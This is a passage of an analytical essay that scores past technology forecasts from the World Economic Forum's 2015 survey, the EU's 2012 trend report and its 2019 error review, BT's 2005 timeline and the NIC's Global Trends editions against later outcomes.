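At least one of the tipping points, the first robotic pharmacist in the United States, had been reached before anyone answered the questionnaire. In 2011 the University of California, San Francisco, opened a hospital pharmacy where robots pick, package and label pills, and American hospitals had used simpler dispensing robots since the 1990s. Respondents expected the tipping point in 2021 on average. A future date was reasonable if they meant a robot that advises patients or holds a pharmacist's licence, which no robot does. The prediction was correct on its most natural reading, but it deserves no credit as foresight.

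The census threshold, a government replacing its census with big data, is a similar case. Denmark compiled its 1981 census entirely from government registers of people, homes and jobs. Finland did the same in 1990, and several other European countries have followed. But in 2015 most people took big data to mean sources such as phone records and online activity, not official registers. No government has replaced its census with phone or online data, so the prediction is only half true.

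The WEF wrote in its press release that 63 per cent of respondents expected the world's "first traffic-light-free city" by 2025. It listed this threshold under "Smart Cities" and evidently meant a city where connected vehicles or sensors had made the lights unnecessary. No such city exists. Read literally, the threshold had already been met in 2015 by Bhutan's capital, Thimphu, which has more than 100,000 inhabitants and no traffic lights. Police officers direct cars by hand at its main junctions.

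These three cases suggest that nobody checked how close each threshold was to being met before the survey went out. Respondents could answer that an event had already happened, but that option helped only those who knew it had.

### Internet access, clothes and glasses

The respondents came closest on internet access. The World Economic Forum put the online share of the world's population at 43 per cent in 2015. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that it had reached 74 per cent by 2025, still short of the survey's 90 per cent threshold.

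A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than most respondents were. About 16 per cent of people were online in 2005, and the share rose by 2.7 percentage points a year over the following decade. Ten more years at that rate gives 70 per cent in 2025, four points below the actual figure. The 79 per cent of respondents who expected 90 per cent or more were at least sixteen points too high. The last people to come online are the hardest to reach, because many are poor, elderly or unable to read, or live where data is expensive.

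The WEF's commentary was more accurate than its respondents' forecasts. The WEF expected three-quarters of the world to have regular internet access "in only a few years". That took about ten years, but three-quarters was the right share for 2025. For smartphones, the WEF cited a forecast by the research firm Forrester that 59 per cent of people would have one by 2019. To reach 90 per cent by 2025, ownership would have had to rise another 31 points in six years. It is still only about 60 per cent, according to estimates from the mobile operators' association GSMA.

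Respondents expected free storage sooner than anything else on the list, in 2018 on average, but it later became more limited. Google began offering unlimited free space for compressed photos in May 2015, ended the offer in 2021, and now gives each user 15 gigabytes across its services. The price of storage had kept falling, but people also wanted to store more, and companies found that they could charge for it.

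Respondents were most confident about clothing, with over 91 per cent expecting a tenth of people to be wearing internet-connected clothes by 2025. The market for these clothes remains tiny, although companies have tried to sell them. In 2017 Google and Levi's launched a denim jacket with a touch-sensitive cuff that controlled the wearer's phone, and Google shut down the supporting app in 2023. Nike sold self-lacing shoes with an app, and withdrew the app in 2024.

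The forecast was closer if watches count as clothes, and the WEF's discussion of this threshold did cover "clothing and accessories" and gave the Apple Watch as an example. Manufacturers now sell roughly 200 million smartwatches and fitness bands a year. If each stays in use for three years, about 600 million people wear one, or around 7 per cent of the world's population. In rich countries the share is well above 10 per cent. So the respondents may have been right about rich countries, where most of them probably lived, but they were wrong about the world as a whole, even counting watches.

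The WEF also quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner, reported by ZDNet, that sales of smartwatches and bands would rise from 70 million in 2015 to 514 million within five years. Sales in 2020 were less than half the forecast.

Internet-connected glasses are at an earlier stage. Google stopped selling the first version of Google Glass to the public in January 2015, two months before the survey. The first connected glasses to sell in large numbers were camera and audio glasses from Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, with several million pairs sold in 2025. Billions of people wear glasses, so a 10 per cent share would require hundreds of millions of connected pairs, or about a hundred million if reading glasses are defined most narrowly.

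### Driverless cars

Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks, so the 10 per cent threshold means about 29 million driverless ones. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It had about 2,500 vehicles in late 2025, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the figure at 4,000 in October 2026. That is about one in every 70,000 American cars and light trucks, and other companies' fleets are too small to change that share much.

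Waymo's robotaxi service is now growing quickly and had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even 20,000 would be less than 0.01 per cent of American cars.

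The WEF contrasted driverless cars with "cars with people behind the steering wheel", so the millions of cars with driver-assistance systems do not count.

The forecast was implausible even for someone who expected the technology to work soon. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, and the average vehicle on the road is more than twelve years old. To put 29 million driverless cars on the road by the end of 2025, manufacturers would have had to sell only driverless cars for almost two years, or make half of all new cars driverless from early 2022. In March 2015 nobody sold a driverless car, and companies were still testing prototypes with safety drivers. Carmakers usually need several years to develop a new model and several more to add an expensive feature to most of their range.

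About 78 per cent of respondents nonetheless expected the threshold by 2025, and only 1 per cent answered "never", the lowest share for any item. They may have answered an easier question, such as whether people would be riding in driverless cars by then. People were doing so by 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public. MGI's estimate for autonomous driving was also far too high, but MGI had at least given a range.

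### Blockchains

About 58 per cent of respondents expected blockchains to hold 10 per cent of world GDP by 2025. A blockchain is a record of transactions kept in matching copies on many computers, so no bank or other central authority has to vouch for it. Bitcoin's was the first to be widely used.

The threshold compares the wealth held on blockchains at one moment with GDP, which is what the world produces in a year. As its starting figure, the WEF put the worth of all bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025 per cent of a world GDP of $80 trillion, so the claim evidently concerns the market value of what blockchains hold.

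That starting figure was too high. About 14 million bitcoins existed in March 2015, each worth roughly $250 to $280, for a total of less than $4 billion. Bitcoin's total value did not reach $20 billion until 2017. Respondents who relied on the WEF's figure would have thought the value had to grow 400-fold relative to GDP, when it had to grow more than 2,000-fold.

All cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion at the end of 2025, or 2.6 per cent of that year's world GDP. They had briefly passed $4 trillion, roughly 3.6 per cent, in October. The forecast missed by a factor of about four, even though the value of cryptocurrencies had grown several hundredfold. The driverless car forecast, in which respondents had much more confidence, missed by a factor of more than 7,000.

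However, the WEF expected people to put property records, contracts and "all kinds of value exchange" on blockchains, whereas most of the $3 trillion is the market price of bitcoin and other coins that people hold in the hope that the price will rise. Dollar-pegged coins came to about $300 billion, and conventional assets such as bonds and shares that companies had recorded on public blockchains came to a few tens of billions. On a strict reading, the share of GDP was well under 1 per cent.

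### An AI on the board

An AI on a corporate board of directors was the only tipping point that fewer than half of respondents expected by 2025. About 45 per cent expected it, and 30.5 per cent answered "never", the highest share for any item.

By some accounts, an AI had already joined a corporate board. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would vote on investments like the other five members. The program scanned biotechnology companies' finances, clinical trials and patents. The firm's Charles Groome said, "It's not what you'd call AI at this stage", and under Hong Kong law a director must normally be human. In 2017 the managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said that VITAL was an observer without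 a vote. VITAL therefore did not meet the survey's threshold.

A stronger case came in the survey's final year. On 2 October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented an AI system named SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). The fund is a joint-stock company that owns most of the country's large state firms. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, and its developers gave it records of the board's decisions since 2008.

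SKAI attended its first meeting, chaired by the prime minister, about two weeks later. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI's report on the fund's purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75 per cent in a year. The fund's chief executive later said that SKAI had "voted on all the items" (Birchall, *Bots in the boardroom*, 2026).

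The significance of this is debatable. SKAI has one of seven votes. Computer specialists who spoke to the Central Asian news site Fergana News called the appointment a publicity stunt, and the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko pointed out that people would write SKAI's instructions and that outsiders would never see them.

SKAI's legal status as a director is also doubtful. Mondaq's *AI joins Samruk-Kazyna's board of directors* says the fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI had joined as an independent director, but Birchall reported that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI remains on the board as a pilot, and if the regulator is right, it votes there without legally being a director.

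The prediction came true, because the threshold requires only an AI on a board, not a lawful or influential one. The margin was narrow. The appointment came in October 2025, which was within the WEF's label of "by 2025" but more than ten years after the survey of March 2015. The practice has not spread far. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote but that it was "very uncommon". Other AI systems have taken lesser positions, such as the non-voting observer that Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed in 2024.

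The event that respondents thought least likely was one of the few that happened. It required only one government to decide that it wanted an AI director, and that country's president had just announced a campaign to digitise everything. Many respondents may have been judging whether an AI would deserve a seat, which is a harder test.

### Leaving out "never"

The WEF excluded respondents who answered "never" before calculating the average dates, so each date is the average only among people who thought the event would happen. This biases the dates separately from the respondents' optimism.

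An invented example shows the effect. Suppose ten people answer a question about flying taxis and another about household robots:

| Answer | Flying taxis | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 people | nobody |
| 2025 | 2 people | 5 people |
| 2035 | nobody | 5 people |
| Never | 5 people | nobody |
| Average without "never" | 2022 | 2030 |

The average predicted date for flying taxis is eight years earlier than the one for household robots, although half the group thinks flying taxis will never come and everyone expects the robots. This is because the averages leave out anyone who answers "never", so a technology's average includes fewer sceptics as more people give up on it.

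Driverless cars and the AI director both had an average date of 2026, but the averages left out respondents who answered "never", who made up 1 per cent for the cars and 30.5 per cent for the director. In an appendix, the World Economic Forum considered counting "never" as an arbitrary number, such as 50, but rejected this as less sound. If it had counted "never" as 50 years, the average wait for an AI director would have been 0.695 × 11 + 0.305 × 50, or about 23 years, which gives 2038. The date for driverless cars would have stayed at 2026.

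The WEF was right that 50 is an arbitrary value for "never", but it could have used the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. "Never" then goes last without needing a number. The median for the AI director falls after 2025, because only 45 per cent of respondents expected it by then. The medians for the other twenty thresholds fall in 2025 or earlier.

The appendix covers only the dates, but the WEF seems to have included the "never" answers when it calculated the 2025 shares. About 70 per cent of respondents expected appliances to dominate home internet traffic by 2025, compared with 78 per cent for driverless cars, yet the average date for the appliances was earlier, at 2024 rather than 2026. The 18.6 per cent who answered "never" for the appliances could explain this. If they are part of the total, then 86 per cent (69.9 ÷ 81.4) of those who thought it would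 ever happen expected it by 2025. The corresponding figure for driverless cars is 79 per cent, which is consistent with their later average date.

The shares are therefore probably free of this bias, but they are still far too high. Removing the sceptics made the published timeline look more certain than the answers were, though it does not explain why so few thresholds had been reached by 2025.

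The questionnaire may explain part of it. The term "tipping point" implies that the shift will happen and only its date is in doubt. The answers also ranged from the present to "20+ years", which puts ten years near the middle, and people who are unsure tend to choose the middle of a scale.

### What the shares can and cannot measure

As with the implantable phone, the share of people who expect an event can be very different from its probability. If all 816 respondents had thought a threshold 55 per cent likely to be reached by 2025, all of them could sensibly have answered "10 years" or less, and the share would have been 100 per cent. Even if their judgement was good, such events would fail to happen by then 45 per cent of the time.

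Expecting 16 successes is therefore too demanding, although the WEF encouraged this by describing the shares as a measure of how likely each event was. It is fairer to assume only that people who answered "10 years" or less thought the event at least as likely as not to happen by then. More than half of the respondents gave such an answer for all the thresholds except the AI director, twenty in total. If the majority had judged well, about ten or more of them should have been reached.

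One of the twenty thresholds, the robotic pharmacist, fully held. Counting the three that partly held and Thimphu's lack of traffic lights brings the total to five. If each threshold had been an independent coin toss, the chance of five or fewer successes would be about 2 per cent. The true chance is higher because the thresholds are related. Someone who underestimates how long people take to replace their cars, clothes and glasses will be wrong about several thresholds at once.

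The shares can also be checked without treating them as probabilities, by testing whether thresholds with higher shares held more often. Of the eleven thresholds with a share above 80 per cent, one held and two partly held. Of the ten with lower shares, one held and one partly held. The comparison is weak because so few held even partly, but the shares did not visibly help readers tell which thresholds would be reached.

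The Brier score measures how inaccurate the shares are if they are read as probabilities, as the press release encouraged. Lower scores are better. The average without the audits is 0.58 if only full successes count, and 0.49 if the three partial successes count as well. Answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25.

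## The European Union's report and its review of past errors (2012 and after)

The World Economic Forum's respondents dated all their predictions, but the European Union's 2012 trend report gives few dates besides 2030, and many of its sentences describe values and moods rather than events. In 2019, the institute that wrote it published a review of failed forecasts that used the report as an example. Enough time has passed to score that review as well.

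### How the institute wrote the report

The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is a joint project in which the EU's institutions study long-term trends. It commissioned its first report from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's own foreign policy think tank. The institute's director, Álvaro de Vasconcelos, edited the report, *Global Trends 2030: Citizens in an Interconnected and Polycentric World*. It appeared in spring 2012, about eight months before the NIC report with the same main title. Mathew Burrows, the NIC report's main author, praised the EUISS report on its back cover.

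The team drew on twelve research papers and discussed its early findings at conferences in seven regions in 2011. It also ran focus groups in nine countries with activists, entrepreneurs and politicians in their twenties, whom local contacts had recommended. Crowds had just overthrown the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, and the institute expected young people with phones to keep pushing governments towards democracy.

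Like the NIC, the institute wrote that it aimed only to map existing trends, not to predict how the world would look in 2030, but it made many statements with "will" and "likely". The report's list of abbreviations uses "AI" for Amnesty International rather than artificial intelligence, and its pages on information technology are mostly about who would have access to the internet and who would control it.

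### Scoring the claims on technology

Most of the verdicts below are interim.

| What the institute expected | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the world's people have internet access by 2030 | Half had it by about 2018, and 74% in 2025 | Held |
| Twitter and China's Weibo are becoming free speech platforms, and this will probably intensify | China tightened its control of Weibo | Failed |
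| Automatic online translation helps to overcome language barriers | Phones translate text, signs and speech | Held |
| Cyber-attacks increase and accompany military operations | Both happened | Held |
| 4G spreads widely in well-governed developing countries | 4G signals reach about nine in ten people worldwide | Held |
| Within five to ten years China has no rare earth metals to spare for export | China exported nearly 50,000 tonnes in 2022 | Failed |
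| For a decade, firms and institutions in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) determine how fast advanced energy technologies spread | By 2022 China made more than 80% of the world's solar panels | Failed |
| Fossil fuels supply 80% of the world's energy in 2030 | They supplied about 80% in 2024 | Not yet due |
| China eventually fails to control its citizens' access to information | "Eventually" sets no date | Too vague to score |
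| People in 2030 are much more aware of belonging to a single human community | Nobody has defined a measure | Too vague to score |

The internet forecast was correct, but it was too easy to meet. By the institute's own figures, 6.4 per cent of people were online in 2000 and 29.7 per cent in 2010. If growth had continued in a straight line from there, half the world would have been online in about 2019 and 76 per cent in 2030. A footnote four pages later forecasts that 99 per cent of people will have access by 2030 if growth stays exponential. Growth cannot stay exponential as a share approaches 100 per cent, and it had already slowed. The two forecasts are so far apart that almost any outcome would have fitted one of them.

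The institute also wrote that, in practice, only electricity supply would ultimately limit connectivity. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and roughly 700 million had no electricity, so at most a third of those offline lacked a connection for want of power.

The institute could have avoided its error about energy, since it noted that China had overtaken the United States as the leading producer of solar cells. But it also wrote that Brazil, China and India had no leading global companies advancing the technology, and concluded that rich countries would lead. Chinese companies then cut the price of solar panels and batteries faster than anyone else, and their exports did more to spread both technologies than any rich country's research.

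The institute's best-known line on technology is that cyberspace is "largely and increasingly an area of freedom of expression". That line describes the present, so the forecast is the claim about Twitter and Weibo that follows it. In March 2012, the month the report is dated, a Chinese order took effect that required Weibo users to register under their real names. From September 2013, a Chinese user could go to prison for posting a false rumour that others reposted 500 times. By 2025, Freedom House, an American group that rates online freedom in about 70 countries, had recorded fifteen yearly declines in a row.

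Other parts of the report were more accurate. The institute expected fierce battles over control of the internet, wrote that some governments would probably care more about surveillance than free access, and warned that states might seal off parts of the network. All of this happened. It also wrote that attacks on an enemy's communications would increasingly accompany ordinary warfare. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukraine's army used.

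### Six causes of error

In 2019 the institute published a short review of old forecasts, *What we got wrong – and why*, by Florence Gaub, one of its analysts. Gaub set aside events that forecasters had missed, such as the Arab Spring, and looked only at things they had expected that did not happen. The review names six causes:

- Status quo bias leads forecasters to overrate the concerns of the present. Around the time of the Arab Spring, many people expected China to become a democracy, and Gaub counts the 2012 report among them.
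- Linear thinking extends a recent trend without asking what might stop it. A 1983 article calculated that American wives aged 25 to 44 would be as likely to have jobs as married men within fifteen years, but the trend levelled off.
- Exclusionary thinking assumes that a new thing must eliminate an old one. Radio, television and the internet did not kill the book.
- Fear and hope both distort judgement. Gaub puts the 2012 report's lines on cyberspace and on the declining legitimacy of war under hope.
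- Forecasters sometimes lack knowledge. In 1937 experts expected the world's oil to last another fifteen years, because they could not count oilfields that nobody had found.
- Some warnings change policy. Programmers fixed the date bug that might have crashed computers on 1 January 2000, and governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

The list is sensible, and its last entry answers the objection that scoring forecasts for accuracy penalizes useful warnings. But the list is hard to test because some errors have more than one cause. Gaub attributes the cyberspace line to hope and status quo bias, and a wrong NIC forecast about Russia to missing knowledge and status quo bias. Without a count of how often each cause occurs, a reader cannot tell which matters most.

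The larger problem is that Gaub examined only failures. Linear thinking appears in many of them, but also in many successes. In Bryce's scoring of older forecasts, extending a numerical trend worked better than any other common technique, so someone who read only the review might give up the technique with the best record.

One of the review's counterexamples is also wrong. To show that the car did not doom the horse, Gaub wrote that the world has 58 million horses, nearly four times as many as in 1914. That implies about 15 million in 1914, but American farms alone had almost 20 million in 1910. The United States now has fewer than seven million, so people who expected cars and tractors to shrink the horse population were right, at least there.

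In *What if...not?* (2022), a later collection from the institute, Gaub warned against judging old errors with hindsight. The 2019 review shows the opposite danger of judging a forecast before its outcome is known.

### Machine translation

Gaub listed computer translation among the failed predictions, arguing that computers lack cultural awareness, humour, context and creativity, so "translation will always require input from a human translator". Gaub suggested that people who had predicted otherwise were probably just hoping to avoid learning foreign languages.

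Gaub presumably meant good translation, and in that sense the claim was reasonable in 2019. Taken literally, it was already false, because by 2016 Google's service was translating more than 100 billion words a day without a translator. In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system matched human translators on Chinese news stories, but machines were still weak at context, as Gaub said. Other researchers showed that professional translators still preferred the human versions when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences.

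Language models removed much of that weakness, because they can take in an entire document at once. In the 2024 contest of the main machine translation conference, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs, although the organisers did not consider machine translation solved. In September 2025 Apple added live translation of conversations to its earphones. Two months later Amazon began offering self-published authors machine translations of their books, which can be sold without a human translator working on them. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI.

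People are still needed for several kinds of translation:

- In medicine and law a mistake can be serious, and somebody has to answer for it. In 2024 the US health department required hospitals and insurers to have a qualified translator check machine translations of critical documents. EU laws are equally binding in 24 languages, and the Commission's translators use machine drafts but remain responsible for the final text.
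- Literary publishers mostly still hire translators, since voice and wordplay matter more in a novel than in a manual.
- Many African and indigenous languages have too little written text for models to learn from, and the quality is much lower.

Gaub's forecast that translation would always need people was therefore wrong within a few years for most everyday text. A weaker claim, that some translation would still need people in the 2020s, would have been correct. The 2012 report's forecast was more accurate than Gaub's. The institute had written only that automatic tools would "help to overcome language barriers", and Gaub did not mention this.

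The review does not name the forecast it dismissed, and whether the dismissal was right depends on which forecast it was. In 1954, after a demonstration with IBM, the linguist Léon Dostert said that computers might translate in important fields within three to five years. That had not happened by 1959, and in 1966 a US government committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Computers did gain the ability Dostert described, but about sixty years later than he suggested. A forecast only that computers would one day translate well was therefore correct.

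### Pandemics and groceries

Gaub gave pandemics as an example of excessive fear, writing that people often assume the worst and that swine flu, which spread in 2009, turned out to be relatively harmless. Covid-19 emerged at the end of the year the review appeared. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The European system did not predict it either. Réchard (2020) pointed out in a European Parliament briefing that the outbreak came less than a year after ESPAS published its third trend report.

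The sentence about swine flu is still defensible, although American health officials estimate that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The mistake was to draw a conclusion about future pandemics from swine flu, because one mild pandemic is almost no evidence of how severe the next will be. If a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, warnings will look exaggerated most of the time even though they are right about the risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Difficulty of Anticipating Global Challenges*, a paper on the lessons of Covid-19, suggests that analysts may rely too much on linear ideas of how events develop. Gaub had warned against the same habit in the same review.

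The remark on groceries has proved more accurate. Gaub wrote that food shopping remained "stubbornly offline" because customers like to choose in person, and that between 0.3 and 7.5 per cent of grocery purchases in EU countries were made online. Lockdowns pushed the online share in Britain, which had the most developed market, to about 15 per cent in early 2021, according to the research firm Kantar. It later settled at around 12 per cent. Germany's share is only a few per cent, and most Europeans still buy most of their food in shops.

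The description was therefore accurate, but the explanation is doubtful. Germans and Britons probably don't differ much in how they like to choose tomatoes. In South Korea, where fast delivery is cheap and cities are dense, more than a fifth of grocery spending is online. This suggests that delivery cost matters at least as much as customer preference.

### The British Telecom timeline

The review's main example of technological wishful thinking is *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), a list of several hundred dated forecasts by two futurologists at British Telecom (BT). They intended it to start workshops, and wrote that they were claiming only that the events were possible. They invited readers to ask whether each date was too soon or too late.

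Gaub cited four of the entries and misjudged two. The review says that BT expected AI in parliament by 2015, but the timeline gives 2016 to 2020. The review also counts as an error the prediction that an AI would win a Nobel Prize in the 2020s, although that decade had not begun. The table includes these entries and some that Gaub did not mention.

| BT's forecast | BT's dates | What has happened | Verdict |
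|---|---|---|---|
| Online community of 100 million people | 2008–2012 | Facebook reached this size in 2008 | Held |
| Half the world online | 2013–2017 | About 2018 | Failed (too early, by about a year) |
| First species brought back from extinction | 2006–2010 | A cloned Pyrenean ibex lived for a few minutes in 2003; no species has returned | Failed |
| Chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from a person | 2006–2010 | In a 2025 experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time | Failed (too early) |
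| Machines write most software | 2013–2017 | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies in 2026 | Failed (too early) |
| AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | None; Albania named an AI system as a minister in 2025 | Failed |
| Language teaching declines because of machine translation | 2020s | Enrolment at American colleges has fallen, but the fall began around 2010 | Not yet due |
| AI awarded a Nobel Prize | 2020s | None; in 2024 people won for work on AI | Not yet due |

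In 2019 the entries on chatbots and software would have looked as silly as the AI politician, but they now look like reasonable forecasts with dates about ten or fifteen years too early. The comparison on internet access is also awkward for the institute, because the BT futurologists, writing seven years earlier, were only about one year off in predicting when half the world would be online, while the EU report allowed until 2030.

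### When a verdict is final

Gaub's review mentions forecasts that came true earlier or later than predicted, and correctly lists self-driving cars among those that would arrive late. Translation also belonged on that list, and perhaps smart glasses did too. Gaub cited Google Glass as a flop, but Meta's glasses sold in the millions six years later.

Whether later events can overturn a verdict on a forecast depends on the form of the claim. If a forecast names an event and a year, the verdict is final once the year has passed. BT's chatbot forecast failed, and better chatbots won't change that. Later events can prove an undated forecast, such as "computers will translate well", right but not wrong. They can prove a claim with "always" or "never" wrong but not right. A single good machine translation, for example, counts against the claim that computers will never translate well. Gaub replaced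 a claim that later events could not refute with one that they could, and they soon refuted it.

A scorer should therefore record the date of each check and return to the undated claims later. Gaub recommended that decision-makers regularly review their own statements about the future. Regular reviews would have caught the error about translation within a few years.

Calling a prediction "too early" requires the same caution, because it implies that the event will eventually happen. The World Economic Forum's respondents were too early about the implantable phone if someone sells one in the future, and mistaken if no one ever does.

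## How later Global Trends editions treated AI (2017 and 2021)

BT's futurologists dated every entry in their 2005 timeline, so readers can now check how far off each one was. The NIC, by contrast, stopped putting a year in the title of Global Trends. Every edition up to 2012 had one, but the sixth was called *Paradox of Progress*. It appeared on 9 January 2017, according to *NIC Releases Global Trends* (2017) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the NIC's parent body. Gregory Treverton, then the NIC's chair, wrote in the opening letter that a year conveys "a false precision".

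The NIC said it also dropped the year because the new edition covered two periods. One outlook covered the five years to January 2022, for the incoming administration, and the other covered the twenty years to the mid-2030s, for longer-term planning. Verdicts on the five-year claims can therefore be final, while those on the twenty-year claims are still interim.

### Artificial intelligence becomes a main theme

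The 2012 edition mentioned artificial intelligence once. In the 2017 edition, the National Intelligence Council included it in the one-page summary of key trends, warning that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust. AI also comes up in passages on taxes, schools, finance, war and international law. The longest discussion is in an annex, in about two pages that also cover social media, blockchains and self-driving cars.

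This was a large correction, though not an especially far-sighted one. MGI had given the automation of knowledge work most of a chapter in 2013. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the White House published a report on AI that October. The NIC also caught up on gene editing and solar power. It discussed the gene-editing method CRISPR at length and wrote that solar power already competed with the retail price of electricity.

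It treated AI mainly as a threat to jobs. In 2012 the NIC had expected automation to threaten factory workers. It now wrote that AI and automation threatened "vast swaths of current jobs", including high-technology manufacturing and "even white-collar services". It expected income-tax revenue to grow more slowly than the economy, or even shrink, as machines replaced labour.

The annex predicted much less disruption. In a box on technology and jobs, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) repeated a projection that machines could take over 45 per cent of the activities people are paid for, then wrote that "fears of widespread displacement have proven unfounded". It expected short-term dislocation in some sectors at most. On the page before, it had written that productivity gains in rich countries might be modest or slow to arrive. Such gains are hard to reconcile with the loss of vast swaths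 of jobs, because output per remaining worker should jump when machines do the work of many people. Both could happen if the displaced workers moved into much less productive jobs, but the NIC did not make that argument. An official could have used the report to support either alarm or reassurance.

### The five-year outlook

The clearest near-term claims about AI and automation were all about work.

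| What the NIC expected by about January 2022 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and AI are likely to disrupt American labour markets further | Unemployment was 4.7% in January 2017 and 4.0% in January 2022 | Failed |
| Self-driving vehicles are likely to be the most dramatic near-term case of technology displacing workers | The number of American lorry drivers rose from about 1.7 million to 1.9 million | Failed (too early) |
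| Automation and cheaper competitors put pressure on the wages of unskilled Chinese workers | Rural migrants' average pay rose by about a third | Too vague to score |

The NIC did not say how much disruption it expected in the United States, so whether its forecast was right depends on how one interprets it. Some warehouses and shops did replace people with machines. But the sentence most naturally means disruption visible in national figures, and the only such disruption in those five years came from Covid-19. By the end of 2021, employers were complaining that they could not find enough workers.

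The claim about vehicles comes from the annex on twenty-year trends, where the NIC calls them a "near-term" example without defining the term. Elsewhere in the report, the NIC uses "near-term" to mean the next five years. The claim about Chinese wages can't be scored because wages can be under pressure and still rise, only more slowly than they otherwise would have.

### The twenty-year outlook

| What the NIC expected by the mid-2030s | Situation in December 2026 | Interim verdict |
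|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles eliminate the need for lorry, taxi and bus drivers | Driverless taxis run in some cities, and nearly all other vehicles have drivers | Not yet due |
| AI makes individually customised learning programmes routine | Many students use chatbots, but few schools build courses around them | Not yet due |
| Laws and treaties on AI and gene editing lag behind the technology | They have lagged | Held |
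| Unmanned and precision weapons shift war from direct clashes towards remote attack | True of much of the fighting in Ukraine, though infantry still fight over trenches | Partly held |
| Gene editing revolutionises medicine | Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in 2023, and few patients have had it | Not yet due |

The claim about laws is the best of these. The NIC reasoned that governments, companies and scientists had different interests, that few policymakers understood the technology, and that agreeing on standards takes longer than developing products. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with rules that depended on each system's purpose. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on models with no single purpose before they passed the law in 2024.

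The NIC also warned that without regulatory standards AI was likely to be "inherently dangerous to humans", even if it was less capable than a human mind. This prediction is hard to score because it is conditional and "dangerous" is vague, but some early cases fit it. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

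**Weapons.** In 2012 the NIC imagined cheap drones mostly in the hands of terrorists. In 2017 it expected states to use them too, and wrote that attackers might send "swarms" of unmanned systems to overwhelm defences. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones at Ukraine in one night. Some Ukrainian drones now have software that steers them to the target when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. The NIC also wrote that "truly autonomous" weapons would spread and could make it easier to start a war, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would be at risk. No war since 2017 clearly began for that reason.

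One of the edition's three scenarios, about rivalry between the major powers, includes a nuclear crisis in which AI plays a small part. In 2028 India and Pakistan abandon a treaty on sharing the Indus, bombs go off in New Delhi, and both armies mobilise. AI systems advising the commanders worsen the crisis by mistaking deterrent signals for aggression, and one side uses a nuclear weapon. The scenario identified a risk that governments came to take seriously, though a scenario cannot be right or wrong. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. India suspended the actual Indus treaty in April 2025 and exchanged air strikes with Pakistan the next month, but neither country used nuclear weapons.

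**Surveillance and misinformation.** The NIC wrote that algorithms could be used to predict who would commit crimes, and that authoritarian states could use monitoring technology to stifle freedom. Both statements are too hedged to score, and both described practices that had already begun. Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang were then introducing a data system that picked out people for questioning or detention. The NIC also worried about people believing and spreading false stories, but it did not mention machines that could invent them until the next edition.

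**Biotechnology.** The NIC wrote that genome editing might create the potential for "designer babies". In November 2018, less than two years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Medical treatments came more slowly. The first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, has an American list price of $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy first. The NIC's example of a disease that gene editing could cure was cystic fibrosis, but the main advance there has been a combination of pills, on sale since 2019, that helps the faulty protein work without changing the gene.

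No claim in the table has a probability or a date more specific than the report's general horizon. The dated events in the 2017 edition, such as a pandemic in 2023 that cuts world travel, appear in its scenarios and invented headlines.

### The 2021 edition

*Global Trends 2040*, which the NIC published in March 2021, has a twelve-page chapter on technology. After consulting technology leaders, the NIC chose to cover AI, biotechnology and new materials in more detail, and AI got about a page and a half. The NIC's expectations are mostly general statements about the world of 2040, and a few have already come true.

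| What the NIC expected | Situation in December 2026 | Interim verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 64 billion objects are online by 2025 | About 20 billion were | Failed (too early) |
| AI improves weapons, defences and cyber security | It guides drones and finds flaws in software | Held |
| Techniques for confusing AI are likely to emerge | Researchers had developed some by 2014 | Held |
| Companies and other organisations have powerful tools for faking video | So does anyone with a phone | Held |
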